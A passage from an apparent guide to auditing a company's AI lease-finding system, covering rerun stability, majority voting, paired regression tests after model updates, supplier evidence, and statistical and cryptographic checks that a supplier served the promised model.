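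As with the missed leases, the estimate is most sensitive to the false-alarm rate. If people grade 200 right outputs and the judge wrongly flags ten, the measured false-alarm rate is 5%, but the true rate could be between about 2.4% and 9%. The corrected error rate could then be anywhere from zero to about 7%. With 2,000 right outputs and 100 false alarms, the range for the corrected error rate narrows to between about 2.6% and 5.1%. The detection rate has less influence here. If the judge caught 40 of 50 wrong outputs, the uncertainty in that rate alone would put the corrected error rate between 3.5% and 4.9%.

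If 4% of outputs are wrong, people would have to grade about 1,250 randomly chosen outputs to collect 50 wrong ones. Those grades alone would give the error rate to within about 1.1 percentage points, which is more precise than the corrected estimate from the judge. For a single batch, a judge is therefore more useful for finding individual errors than for estimating how many there are. The auditor can save work on estimates for later batches by reusing the judge's measured rates, as long as the judge, its instructions, the system and the kind of document stay the same.

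The formula can also give a negative error rate, which is impossible, for example if the judge flags 3% of a later batch when its false-alarm rate is supposed to be 5%. Chance could explain this in a small batch, but in a large one the false-alarm rate probably no longer applies, and people need to grade a new set of outputs before the auditor uses the correction again.

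## Repeating runs and testing again after changes

Auditors learn very little from rerunning a language model once, but they can measure how stable its answers are with a planned series of reruns. They can also rerun the model after an update to check whether the system still performs as well as it did in earlier tests.

### What a rerun can still show

Suppose the run record has a "yes" for the haulage agreement, and the auditor sends the saved full input to the system 20 more times. If 17 runs give "yes" and three give "no", the recorded answer is typical of the system, and the contract is a borderline case. If all 20 give "no", the auditor can be 95% confident that the current system answers "yes" to this input less than 14% of the time. The recorded "yes" may have been a rare result, but it is more likely that the model has changed or the record is incomplete.

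### Repeating runs with everything frozen

To measure stability across many contracts, the auditor needs a reference set, which is a fixed collection of test items whose correct answers people worked out without using the system. Say the company has a reference set of 300 contracts and deliberately included many difficult ones, so the lease finder gets only 90% of them right. The auditor can then test stability as follows:

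1. Freeze the full input of each contract by reusing the saved instructions, retrieved passages, earlier conversation and tool results. For an agent, software can replay the stored tool results. If the agent makes a call that is not in the record, the auditor counts that run as different.
2. Decide how many times to run each contract, and run all of them that many times at the company's normal settings.
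3. Reduce each output to its conclusion, and compare the conclusions.
4. Report the share of contracts whose conclusion changed, together with the number of runs.

Auditors who freeze the input can easily forget the date. Many models come with a template that formats each request and inserts the current date before the user's message. In *The Date You Didn't Set*, Zahran, Fouda and Khasawneh (2026) varied only this date in tests of six open models, using questions whose answers did not depend on it. Moving the date by one day switched a median of 4.3% of answers between right and wrong, and choosing two random dates from 2024 to 2026 switched 6.6%. Accuracy changed by only about two percentage points because most of the switches cancelled out. When the date also stayed the same, the reruns were identical. The models were fairly small, and larger ones may be less sensitive. Even so, an auditor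 who reruns a May request in February should set the date back to May.

More runs reveal more changes in a system's answers. If a system gives one answer about a contract 80% of the time and another 20% of the time, two runs will differ 32% of the time, five runs will include both answers 67% of the time, and ten runs will do so 89% of the time. A supplier that reports that 3% of answers changed across two runs may therefore have a less stable system than one that reports 5% across ten.

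Comparing the wording of answers would greatly exaggerate the instability. Zahran and colleagues found that the text of the final answer differed between two dates in 38% to 81% of cases, depending on the model, while only 2.7% to 15.9% of answers switched between right and wrong. Software can compare the conclusions exactly for a yes-or-no question, but longer outputs, such as lists of obligations, need to be compared by meaning. In tests by Tetteh and colleagues, a program that matched hazards by shared words reported match rates 43 to 61 percentage points lower than one that compared meanings. They treat the higher rate as an upper bound, since comparing meanings can also match items that differ in an important detail.

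### Letting the context vary

After the frozen test, the auditor repeats it with one part of the context free to change. In one version, the system searches for documents afresh in every run, preferably on different days, since searches a minute apart may return the same passages. In another, the passages stay frozen and each run uses a different wording of the request. With five runs per contract each time, the results might be:

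| Test | Contracts whose answer changed |
|---|---|
| Everything frozen | 36 of 300 (12%) |
| Fresh retrieval, same wording | 57 of 300 (19%) |
| Five wordings, same passages | 45 of 300 (15%) |

Here the search adds more variation than the wording, so the company should work on the search first. The auditor should also look at which contracts' results changed. If most of the additional ones refer to a master agreement in another folder, the system probably doesn't find that agreement reliably.

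An auditor who runs each wording only once can't tell whether a particular contract's answer changed because of the wording or by chance. Running every wording several times, as Lai and colleagues did, separates the two. Choosing a model after one run is also risky. In their tests, which of the six models scored best depended on the run and the wording for 97% of the graduate-level science questions.

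### Why stable answers can still be wrong

A company may respond to unstable answers by running each contract five times and taking the majority answer. How much this helps depends on how the errors arise. If every run has an independent 10% chance of being wrong, the majority is wrong only when at least three of the five runs are:

10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ = 0.0086, or 0.86%

But the same 10% error rate can arise in other ways:

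| How the errors arise | Error rate of one run | Error rate of a majority of five |
|---|---|---|
| Every contract has a 10% chance of a wrong answer in each run | 10% | 0.86% |
| 8% of contracts are always wrong, and the other errors are random | 10% | 8% |
| The same 10% of contracts are always wrong | 10% | 10% |
| One contract in six is wrong 60% of the time, and the rest are always right | 10% | 11.4% |

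In the last row, voting raises the error rate on a contract from 60% in single runs to 68%. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) found this effect on most of the hard science problems in its test of small models. When a model's most likely answer is wrong, adding votes makes that answer more likely to win. Voting can also hurt larger models. In *Disagreement-Based Cross-Model Routing for Implicit Video Question Answering* (2026), the majority of three runs of Google's Gemini scored 77.4% on questions about videos, while a single run scored 78.5%. The model tended to misread a scene the same way in two or all three runs.

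Researchers often measure disagreement between runs with semantic entropy. They group the answers by meaning and calculate, where q is the share of answers in each group:

semantic entropy = −Σ q × log₂ q

The entropy is 0 if five runs all give "yes", and 0.72 if four give "yes" and one gives "no". Mudgal (2026), in *Can Small Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, used this measure to decide when a small model should pass a question to a larger one. The measure failed for Gemma3-1B, a small Google model, which had near-zero semantic entropy on all five tests although it answered only 40% to 65% of the questions correctly. The model kept giving the same wrong answers, so the measure did not show that those questions should be passed on. Each test had at most 50 questions, so the accuracy figures are rough.

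Larger models also repeat wrong answers. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) analysed 265,000 answers collected by 53 people on a graduate course, with 50 runs per question. In 77% of cases involving difficult science questions, OpenAI's gpt-4.1 gave the same answer in at least 80% of runs, and in 48% of those cases that answer was wrong. A smaller model from the same family was less consistent but about as accurate. The participants wrote their own instructions and did not record the exact model versions, although Ding later saw the same pattern in a small test with a recorded version. Newer models answer far more of these questions correctly, so the 48% does not apply to them, but auditors still cannot assume that a consistent answer is right.

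Models that reason before answering may repeat their mistakes more. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, switched reasoning on and off in the same two models. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same question were more likely to match with reasoning on, typically by about 13 percentage points. The models also made fewer mistakes with reasoning on, so voting helped about as much overall as it did without reasoning. The increase in matching errors matters most for open answers, such as the end date of a lease, because two wrong answers to a yes-or-no question always match.

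### Agreement between different models

The FRC lists repeated attempts among the ways to reduce deficient output, and notes that using different models can reduce it further because their abilities and biases differ. The benefit depends on how often the models make the same mistakes. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for the rate at which two models both accept a false claim, where p₁ and p₂ are their error rates on false claims and ρ is the correlation between their errors:

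shared error rate = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

For a missed lease, the false claim is "this contract contains no lease". Suppose the company's model and the auditor's model each miss 8% of the 1,240 leases, or about 99:

| Correlation between the models' errors | Leases that both models miss | Share of one model's misses that the other exposes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 92% |
| 0.3 | 35 | 64% |
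| 0.6 | 63 | 37% |
| 1 | 99 | 0% |

Even a modest correlation of 0.3 more than quadruples the number of leases that both models miss. In tests of 15 open models, Gorbett and colleagues found that up to 37% of the claims that two models both accepted were false. Choosing models from different families helped little, if at all. When the researchers judged claims from the models' internal activity instead of their text, this lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the shared error rate fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another way of reading that activity, the shared error rate rose slightly.

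Adding more models does not necessarily solve the problem. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) compared 15 models on multiple-choice legal questions. The majority answer was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5% of the time. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model answered correctly, but when models were wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A company with similar results would do better to use the best model alone.

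Auditors can expose some shared errors, even when they don't know the right answer, by asking a model about opposite claims separately. If the model accepts both "this contract contains a lease" and "this contract contains no lease", it must be wrong about one of them. But this check won't catch a model that accepts the false claim and rejects the true one, because its answers are consistent.

### When to send a contract to a person

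Disagreement is more informative than agreement. If two runs on the same contract give "yes" and "no", one of them is wrong, and a person should find out which. Before relying on this as a control, the company should use the reference set to measure how many errors it catches. In the frozen test, the results might be:

| | Contracts | Majority answer wrong | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer changed between runs | 36 | 12 | 33% |
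| Same answer in all five runs | 264 | 18 | 7% |

A contract whose answer changed is about five times as likely to be wrong as one whose answer stayed the same, so it is worthwhile to have a person review these 36. But reviewing them catches only 12 of the 30 errors. The auditor still has to draw a random sample from the contracts with steady answers, and should treat them as a separate stratum.

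Disagreement is a poor signal if a model's answers almost never differ, as with Gemma3-1B. It worked better for some of the other small models Mudgal tested. Sending a larger Qwen model the questions on which a very small one's five answers varied most raised accuracy by an average of 21 percentage points. Ding likewise found agreement more useful for mid-range models than for the most consistent one.

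Since a missed lease does more harm than a false alarm, the company could send a contract to a person if even one of five runs gives "yes", rather than following the majority. If the model detects an unusual lease in only 30% of runs, a majority vote finds it 16% of the time, while the any-"yes" rule finds it 83% of the time. The any-"yes" rule also produces more false alarms. A contract without a lease that gets a wrong "yes" in 5% of runs would go to a person 23% of the time.

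### How long a test result stays valid

A test result applies to the system as it was during the test, including its model, instructions, documents and tools. The result has no fixed expiry date, because a system may stay the same for a year or change the next morning.

The model's name is weak evidence that nothing has changed. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) traced the name "deepseek-chat" through the public release notes of the Chinese developer DeepSeek and found that it stayed the same for 19 months while the model behind it went through ten releases. Customers could have learned of these changes from the notes, but not from the name in the log alone.

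Outside monitoring suggests that unannounced changes are fairly common. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, sent the letter "x" every hour to 189 hosted models for more than four months and tracked the probabilities of the first token of each reply. They found 37 suspected changes at seven of the ten providers, an average of 0.86 per hosted model per year. Of these, 34 affected models with published weights, and none affected OpenAI's 19 models. No provider confirmed the changes, and the method cannot distinguish a new model from new server software.

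Ordinary monitoring can miss such changes. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) points out that a system that counts software errors will not raise an alarm, because the changed model still returns normal-looking answers. A fault may also affect only some requests. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) reports that infrastructure bugs at Anthropic in 2025 degraded up to 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at the peak and went undetected for weeks. If a fault hits 16% of requests at random, five test requests have a 42% chance of missing it, while 20 have a 3% chance.

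A company can watch for changes by running a small group of fixed items every day. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), a study of essay grading, such items revealed within hours that a provider had restricted access to one of its models. Borderline items work best. Chauvin and colleagues looked for short inputs to which a model gives different first tokens even at its lowest temperature, because a tiny change in the model can shift the balance between them. A shift in these answers is a reason to run the full reference set, but it does not show that accuracy has fallen.

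### Recertification triggers and a change inventory

The FRC gives five reasons why an audit firm may choose to recertify an AI tool:

- an update to a component or input materially alters the tool's performance
- the firm wants to use the tool for a materially different purpose
- someone observes performance problems
- auditing standards, regulatory guidance or the firm's own policies change in a relevant way
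- a certain amount of time has passed.

The first trigger is hard to apply because a firm cannot know whether an update materially changed the tool's performance until it has tested the updated tool. So the firm needs to run a short test after every change, and a full recertification if that test shows a problem. The guidance does not specify how much time should pass, so the firm has to set an interval. For a tool used on annual audits, testing before each audit season would be a sensible minimum.

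To know when to test, the organisation needs a list of everything that can change:

| What can change | What to record | What to test after a change |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Exact version and the dates of use | The full reference set |
| Server hardware and software | Whatever the supplier discloses | The daily items, then the full set if answers shift |
| Instructions and inserted text, including the date | Every version, its author and approver | The full reference set |
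| Settings | Temperature, length limit and reasoning mode | Stability, then the full reference set |
| Retrieval source | Documents added or removed, and changes to the search | Whether the key clauses still reach the model |
| Tools | Version and permissions | Items that depend on the tool |
| Safety filters and choice of model for each request | Supplier notices and any version information | Ordinary items that a filter might block by mistake |
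| Kinds of contract | The number of each type, every quarter | A new sample of any type that has grown |
| Definition of a right answer | Changes to accounting rules or company policy | The answers in the reference set |

If the company uses a model judge, the judge needs its own entries. In all five version changes that *LLM Judges as Raters* tested, the new model graded more harshly or more leniently than the old one. Updating the judge could therefore change the company's measured error rate even if the lease finder stayed the same.

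Changing several things at once makes the cause of a problem hard to find. *AI Assurance* (2026) rates changing the model and the instructions together as the riskiest kind of change, and recommends testing one of them separately first. For example, the company could run the new model with the old instructions and then add the new instructions. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) proposes software that blocks an update until it passes the tests. Such software works only if the customer controls when the update happens, so a customer whose supplier changes the model without notice still needs the daily items.

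### Comparing answers before and after an update

Suppose the company updates its model and runs the 300 reference contracts once on each version:

| | Right after the update | Wrong after the update | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right before the update | 252 | 18 | 270 |
| Wrong before the update | 6 | 24 | 30 |
| Total | 258 | 42 | 300 |

Accuracy fell from 90% to 86%. To find out whether chance could explain the fall, the auditor can use an exact paired test, also called the exact McNemar test:

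1. Ignore the 276 contracts that were right both times or wrong both times, since they favour neither version.
2. Count the changes in each direction. Here, 18 answers became wrong and six became right.
3. Assume that the update made no difference, so that each of the 24 changes was equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss.
4. Calculate the chance of a split at least as uneven as 18 to 6. The chance of six or fewer heads in 24 tosses is 1.13%, and doubling it to include both directions gives p ≈ 0.023.

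If the update had no effect, a split this uneven would happen about 2.3% of the time, so this is fairly strong evidence that the new version is worse on contracts like these.

The paired test is appropriate because both versions answered the same contracts. A test for two separate samples would treat 270 out of 300 and 258 out of 300 as results from different contracts and give p ≈ 0.13. It would allow for one version having received easier contracts, which cannot have happened here.

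The auditor should judge whether the new version is acceptable by comparing its error rates with the tolerable limits, because the p-value does not measure acceptability. The 95% range for the fall in accuracy is about 0.8 to 7.2 percentage points. A high p-value would not prove that the update was harmless. If nine answers had become wrong and three had become right, p would be about 0.15, but the data would still be consistent with a fall of four points.

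The auditor should read all 24 contracts whose answers changed. *RADE* (2026) proposes tracking the share of items whose outcome changes between versions (here 8%), mainly to identify which items need inspection. The reference answer is sometimes wrong, so the auditor should check it for the six apparent improvements as well as the 18 apparent declines. Correcting reference answers only among the declines would make the update look better than it was.

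An update can also improve results overall while worsening them for one kind of contract. Cacioli (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, ran 2,000 exam questions ten times each on Llama 3 and on its successor, Llama 3.1. Accuracy rose by 1.6 percentage points, but answers got reliably worse on 10.3% of the questions and reliably better on 11.0%. Among the questions that could show a change, more got worse than better in physics, while economics, law and psychology improved. These were small models, but the same could happen with haulage contracts. The auditor should therefore compare the versions within each stratum. Testing only the contracts that seem most at risk is not enough, because *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) found no measure that reliably predicted which items would get worse.

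### Measuring ordinary variation first

Some of the 24 answers might have changed without any update, so the company should run the old version at least twice on the reference set before updating. If eight answers become wrong in the second run and seven become right, 15 answers have changed without an update, and most of the 24 later changes could be ordinary variation. The uneven split among those 24, with 18 becoming wrong and 6 becoming right, is the evidence against the new version, since random changes should go both ways about equally.

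The test also assumes that the changes are independent. That assumption fails if something affects a whole run, such as a new date in the hidden instructions or a server fault. If two runs of the old version on different days had split 16 to 5, the auditor could not blame the update for a split of 18 to 6. This check needs at least two runs, and several runs on different days are better.

How much answers ordinarily vary between runs depends heavily on the model. *Most of the LLM Routing Gap Is Task Type* (2026) ran a 294-item test twice and found that 32 of DeepSeek V4 Flash's answers switched between right and wrong, while none of Gemini 3.7 Flash's did. If 20 answers switched after an update, that would be unusual for Gemini but within DeepSeek's ordinary variation.

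A biased reference set can also create an apparent decline. If the company built the set from contracts that the old version got right in one run, a second run of the same version can only match that result or do worse. The paired test would then make the system appear to have gotten worse even if nothing had changed. The company should choose the contracts without looking at the system's answers, and use a fresh run of the old version as the baseline.

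The auditor needs several runs of each version to find out which individual contracts changed because of the update. Cacioli compared the ten-run results for Llama with single runs at temperature zero. The single runs missed 42% of the questions that had reliably changed, and a quarter of the changes they showed were not reliable. About three runs per question would have been enough for a reliability of 0.90 on a scale where 1 is perfect. With several runs, the auditor calculates each contract's share of right answers before and after the update and bases the comparison on the 300 differences.

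Repeating a test that gave a surprising result can keep a company from acting on chance. When Tetteh and colleagues gave their tool different instructions, the number of safety principles it covered appeared to jump. The jump disappeared when they repeated the test with fixed settings.

### Keeping the reference set useful

A reference set loses value when the system has, in effect, seen the answers. A supplier may train a new model on published contracts or on customers' requests. Perhaps more often, the company's own staff adjust the instructions until the system passes the test on these 300 contracts. Accuracy on the set then rises without a similar improvement on other contracts.

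The auditor can check for this by testing new contracts of similar difficulty. If the system gets 96% of the 300 old contracts right but only 88% of 100 new ones, chance is an unlikely explanation (p ≈ 0.004). The paired test does not apply here, because the two groups contain different contracts. The auditor can also change the decisive fact in an old contract, as in the test of whether an answer relies on its source. A model that has memorised the original answer may repeat it despite the change.

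To reduce the risk, the company can withhold part of the test set from the people who write the instructions, and use an account whose terms prohibit the supplier from training on its requests. Abraham and Bucknall suggest rotating test sets or giving qualified outsiders tests that are not public. They warn that these measures will not completely stop providers from optimising for the tests while behaviour changes elsewhere.

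A test set can also become out of date. The company may start signing contracts unlike its old ones, such as for battery storage or dedicated servers, or a change in the accounting rules may alter the right answers. *RADE* recommends testing every update on both a permanent set and a fresh one. The permanent set allows comparisons over time, while the fresh one shows how the system handles current work.

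The difficulty of the test cases also matters. More than half of the questions in Cacioli's Llama comparison were always right or always wrong in both versions, so they could not show any change. A useful set contains many borderline contracts and some easy ones that would reveal a serious breakdown.

The company could replace about a quarter of the test set each year with contracts from random samples that people have recently judged. It should run the current version on the new contracts before the supplier retires that version, because a paired comparison needs both versions' answers to the same contracts. If the right answer for an old contract changes, someone should correct the recorded answer and rescore both versions' stored answers.

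## Getting evidence about systems run by outside suppliers

A company that buys access to a model may not know when the supplier will retire a version, or which version answered last month. It sends each contract to the supplier over the internet and gets text back. Neither the company nor its auditor can inspect the training data, the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) or the software on the supplier's servers. Several suppliers may be involved. For example, a software firm might sell the company a tool for finding leases and buy access to the model through a reseller, which passes each request to the developer or to someone else's servers.

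The auditor can still estimate how often the answers were wrong by checking a sample against the contracts. The supplier's cooperation matters more for establishing which model gave the answers, and therefore whether an earlier test applies to them.

### What each kind of evidence establishes

The table ranks the evidence, strongest first, for an auditor who wants to know whether the outputs were right.

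| Evidence | What it establishes | Period covered | What it leaves out about correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| The auditor's own tests | The error rate on the company's own documents | The period sampled, or the day of the test for new runs | Why errors happened, and how the next version will perform |
| Direct access to the supplier's systems and staff | Which version ran, and how | Whatever the parties agree and the records cover | Whether the answers on these contracts were right |
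| A service auditor's report | Whether the supplier's controls worked | Often six to twelve months, or a single date | Usually everything about individual answers |
| Contract terms on versions and logs | What the supplier must do and hand over | The life of the contract | Whether the supplier complied, and whether the promised version is accurate |
| Supplier documentation and system cards | What the developer reports about the model and its tests | Usually the version at release | Performance on the company's task |
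| An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | That the organisation has a system for managing AI | Usually three years, with yearly checks | Any error rate |

Which evidence comes first depends on the question. If the auditor wants to know which version ran last May, new tests are nearly useless, so the supplier's records or direct access come first.

### Contract terms and supplier documents

Contract terms are weak evidence by themselves, but they can entitle the auditor to better evidence. Useful terms would require the supplier to:

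- keep a named version available for a stated time and give notice before changing it
- return an exact version identifier with every answer
- keep its logs until the audit is over
- share any service auditor's report and answer the auditor's questions about it
- get the same commitments from the firms it buys from.

A small customer may have to accept standard terms, so it should check them before choosing a supplier.

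A system card is a document in which a developer describes a model and reports how it tested the model's abilities and safety. It can reveal known weaknesses that the auditor should test for, but it is usually much less specific about training data. The *Anthropic Transparency Report*, an assessment by the Stanford research centre CRFM, quotes the card for two Claude 4 models, which lists broad categories such as public web pages, third-party data and data from users who opted in. An auditor cannot tell from these categories whether a published contract in the company's reference set was also in the training data.

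Even a cooperative supplier may not have the information an auditor needs. Verma and colleagues link poor documentation to missing details about irregularities in data processing, particularly in datasets developers bought from outside vendors.

### Service auditors' reports and certificates

A service auditor examines the controls of a supplier that customers and their auditors need to rely on. In the United States, a SOC 1 report covers controls that matter to customers' financial reporting. A SOC 2 report covers security and, if the supplier chooses, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. A Type 1 report gives an opinion on the design of the controls on one date. For a Type 2 report, the auditor also tests whether the controls worked over a period, so it is much more useful to someone auditing a whole year.

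Suppose the supplier of the lease finder provides a SOC 2 Type 2 report. Before relying on it, the auditor should check four things:

1. **The period.** If the report ends on 30 September and the company's year ends on 31 December, nobody has tested the last three months. Suppliers often issue a letter stating that nothing important has changed since, but that is only the supplier's own statement.
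2. **The excluded suppliers.** The report may cover the software firm and leave out the developer whose model reads the contracts.
3. **The customer's part.** Such reports usually assume that customers operate certain controls themselves, such as reviewing outputs. If the company doesn't, the supplier's controls may not be enough.
4. **The tests.** A control over processing integrity might ensure that every request gets an answer. The service auditor can find that it worked perfectly without reading a single contract.

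A good report can still help considerably. If the service auditor tested the supplier's controls over model changes, the company's auditor has better reason to believe that the same version of the model ran from March to August.

ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for managing AI within an organisation, including responsibilities, risk assessment and continual improvement. A certificate shows that a certification body found that the supplier's management system met the standard within a stated scope, which may cover only some of the supplier's products or offices. A certified supplier could follow its procedures carefully and still sell a model that misses 8% of leases.

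### Testing which model answered

Auditors cannot reliably tell which model wrote an answer from the answer's quality. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) points out that a routing service could secretly substitute another model to save money, or an attacker could tamper with the text on its way to the user. Asking the model for its name is not a reliable check, because hidden instructions can dictate the reply.

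Statistical tests compare many replies with those expected from the model the supplier promised. An early one, called model equality testing, compared text sampled from an interface with text sampled from a reference copy of the model. According to *One Token Is Enough* (Bruckner, 2026), the test's main finding was that a third of the interfaces tested for Meta's Llama models deviated from the reference weights. That did not prove fraud, because honest suppliers also change settings that affect the text.

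Later work tries to allow for those settings. Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, designed a test for a supplier that sends only some requests to a cheaper model. It works as follows:

1. The auditor sends 200 ordinary requests and keeps one reply to each.
2. The auditor runs a local copy of the promised model and calculates how surprising it finds each reply.
3. The auditor picks the single temperature at which the surprise scores balance around zero. This removes most of the effect of honest differences in settings, which tend to shift all the replies together.
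4. The auditor counts the replies that are still very surprising and compares the count with a limit.

The surprise of a token is −ln(p), where p is the probability the local model gives it. The score for a reply is:

z = (total surprise − expected total surprise) ÷ standard deviation

Suppose the local model gives a one-token reply a 95% chance of being "yes" and a 5% chance of being "no". The surprise is 0.05 for "yes" and 3.00 for "no", the expected surprise is 0.20, and the standard deviation is 0.64. A "no" scores about 4.4, which is above the test's cut-off of 3. But the promised model would still reply "no" one time in 20, so a single surprising reply is only weak evidence against the supplier. Mei and colleagues instead set a limit on how many of 200 replies could score above 3. They chose it by running the promised model themselves under 16 to 19 legitimate combinations of settings.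 The test raised an alarm when the count exceeded the limit, which ranged from five to eight depending on the model and type of request.

Mei and colleagues tried the test on 26 apparently honest interfaces serving a Qwen or a Gemma model, and the false-alarm rate was at most 6.9%. When 10% of requests went to a substitute model, the test detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. Each audit cost less than 16 cents in fees and took two to eight minutes on a graphics chip. Adapted versions of two older tests, including model equality testing, never detected 10% substitution when the researchers calibrated them to tolerate the same range of settings.

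Closely related models were much harder to detect. When the substitute was the previous release of the same Qwen model, the detection rate for short replies was 33% in one case, rising to 62% with 400 requests. For longer replies from the same release on its developer's own platform, the rate never exceeded 7%, even when a quarter of the requests went to that release. If a reseller sent 10% of the 12,000 supplier contracts to last year's model, about 1,200 answers would come from the wrong version, and the auditor might well not detect the substitution.

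The test can also raise an alarm for an innocent reason. One supplier openly added its own instructions to every request, and the test flagged it in 79% of audits with short replies and 99% with longer ones. When the researchers calibrated the test without the settings that discourage repetition, the false-alarm rate for the Qwen developer's own interface rose to 26.9% on short replies.

An auditor could in principle apply the test to last May's run records, since it needs only the requests, the replies and the weights. That would be valuable because most identity tests cover only the day they are run. But Mei and colleagues tested replies they collected themselves, so the auditor would first have to calibrate the test on contract requests. The test also can't be used for models whose weights are secret, which include most of the leading American ones.

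For those models, the auditor can compare a reseller with the developer's official interface. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses five simple questions that ask the model to pick an item from a list, such as a number or a colour. Models differ in which items they pick most often, so the auditor asks each question 50 times through the reseller and compares the answers with 1,000 stored answers from the official interface.

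Suppose the official model picks 7 in 600 of 1,000 replies, while the reseller's picks it in 15 of 50. If both had the same preferences, the best estimate of the share of sevens would be 615/1,050, or 58.6%, and the auditor would expect about 29 from the reseller. A chi-squared test, which measures how far the counts are from those expected, gives p < 0.0001. The method then combines the results for the five questions:

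T = average of tan[π(0.5 − p)], and combined p = 0.5 − arctan(T)/π

If one question gives p = 0.0001 and the other four give 0.5, the combined p is 0.0005, so one question that reveals a difference is enough, even if the others show none.

Miao and colleagues tested 16 models, including Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol, in all 240 combinations of promised and substituted model. For the four promised models they examined most closely, the method reached the right decision more than 99.5% of the time with 250 requests, at a cost of 0.3 to 4.8 cents. Collecting the reference answers cost up to 96 cents. These results apply to resellers that replace the model on every request. The researchers studied resellers that replace it on only some requests in simulations alone.

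A reseller could defeat this method by recognising the repeated questions and sending only those to the real model. The test can also reject an honest reseller after a change of settings. Even if neither happens, an auditor who runs a test with a 5% false-alarm rate every month has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. An alarm is a reason to repeat the test with new requests, ask about settings and run the reference set, but it does not by itself justify accusing the supplier.

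### Proving that the supplier ran the model

Cryptography offers stronger evidence. The supplier first publishes a commitment, which is a short code tied to one exact set of model weights that doesn't reveal them. It can then attach to each reply a proof that the committed model produced it, and anyone can check the proof without seeing the weights.

The obstacle has been the amount of computation required. In February 2026, *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) still described such proofs as thousands of times slower than running the model normally. By November, Anthropic and its academic and industry partners had greatly reduced this overhead with a prototype called FlashProve. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, reports that FlashProve needed about 72 times the normal computing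 power per graphics chip with Llama 4 Maverick, a 400-billion-parameter model, and about 94 times under the heaviest load tested.

An ordinary computer with 24 processing threads can check the proof for a request of 1,024 tokens in 17 seconds, so an auditor could check 300 such proofs in about 85 minutes. Each proof takes up about 19 megabytes. The developers verified the design with a proof assistant, which is software that checks mathematical reasoning, but they do not promise that the paper, the verified design and the running code all match.

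Even a 72-fold cost is too high for every request. The supplier could instead prove a random sample, which is the idea behind IMMACULATE.

### How IMMACULATE checks a random subset

Guo, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *IMMACULATE*, published in February 2026, start from the supplier's incentives. A supplier that cheats to save money has to cheat often, so an auditor can catch it without checking every request. The procedure is:

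1. The supplier publishes a commitment to the full-precision version of its model, which rounds numbers less than the version it runs for customers.
2. For each request, the supplier runs the model as usual and saves data about each choice of token, up to about one kilobyte per token. It sends the user a hash of this data with the reply.
3. The auditor sends requests that look like any other customer's. After receiving a reply, the auditor reveals who they are and demands a proof.
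4. The supplier runs the committed model at full precision on the same request, forcing it to make the same choices, and measures how far its probabilities are from those in the original run.
5. The supplier proves that it did this correctly, and the auditor flags the reply if too many of the distances are large.

The fourth step allows for rounding. Forcing the same choices keeps the two runs comparable even where rounding would have tipped a near tie.

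One measure of distance is half the sum of the differences between the two sets of probabilities. Say the original run gave "yes", "no" and "unclear" probabilities of 66.5%, 24.5% and 9%, and the full-precision run gives 50%, 35% and 15%. The differences of 16.5, 10.5 and 6 points add up to 33, so the distance is 16.5 points, or 0.165. Rounding rarely has such a large effect. With a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, only 0.017% of distances exceeded 0.1 in honest runs. The share was 1.7% when the supplier secretly used coarser rounding to save money, and 11% when it used a much smaller model.

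To work out how many requests to check, Guo and colleagues suppose that the supplier cheats on 10% of requests and that a check catches a dishonest reply only 1% of the time. Each check then has a 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 chance of exposing the supplier. The number needed for a 95% chance is:

N = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − 0.001) ≈ 3,000

This is the sample-size formula for finding at least one error, with a rate of 0.1%. The required sample size depends heavily on what the supplier does. In the tests, a check caught coarser rounding 1.3% to 10.3% of the time, and a smaller model at least 42% of the time.

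| Share of requests affected | Chance that a check catches one | Checks for 95% detection |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 42% | 70 |
| 10% | 1% | 3,000 |
| 1% | 42% | 710 |
| 1% | 1% | 30,000 |

The calculation assumes that the test never flags an honest reply. Guo and colleagues estimate the false-alarm rate at below one in 100,000, but they ran only a few thousand requests, so the estimate relies on a statistical model of rare events. At exactly that rate, an honest supplier would get at least one flag on about 3% of days with 3,000 checks. They therefore allow up to three flags a day. This protects honest suppliers but cuts the daily chance of catching a dishonest one from 95% to about 35%. Reaching 95% again takes a week, or 21,000 checks.

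The checks add little work for an honest supplier. Saving the extra data slowed the four tested models by 0.3% to 1%. Proving a request took 400 to 900 times as long as answering it, but this is a small share of the total work for a supplier that handles billions of requests and proves a few thousand. The share is larger for a single customer, since 3,000 checks would equal a quarter of the company's 12,000 contracts. A regulator or industry body could run the checks more efficiently on behalf of all customers.

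The guarantee depends on the supplier publishing the commitment, answering demands for proof, and being unable to tell the auditor from other customers. It covers only a supplier that is motivated by profit and cheats on at least 10% of requests, so the method is not designed for an attacker who spends extra money to alter one customer's answers. The prototype runs the check inside a protected area of a processor instead of using purely mathematical proofs, so the auditor has to trust the hardware.

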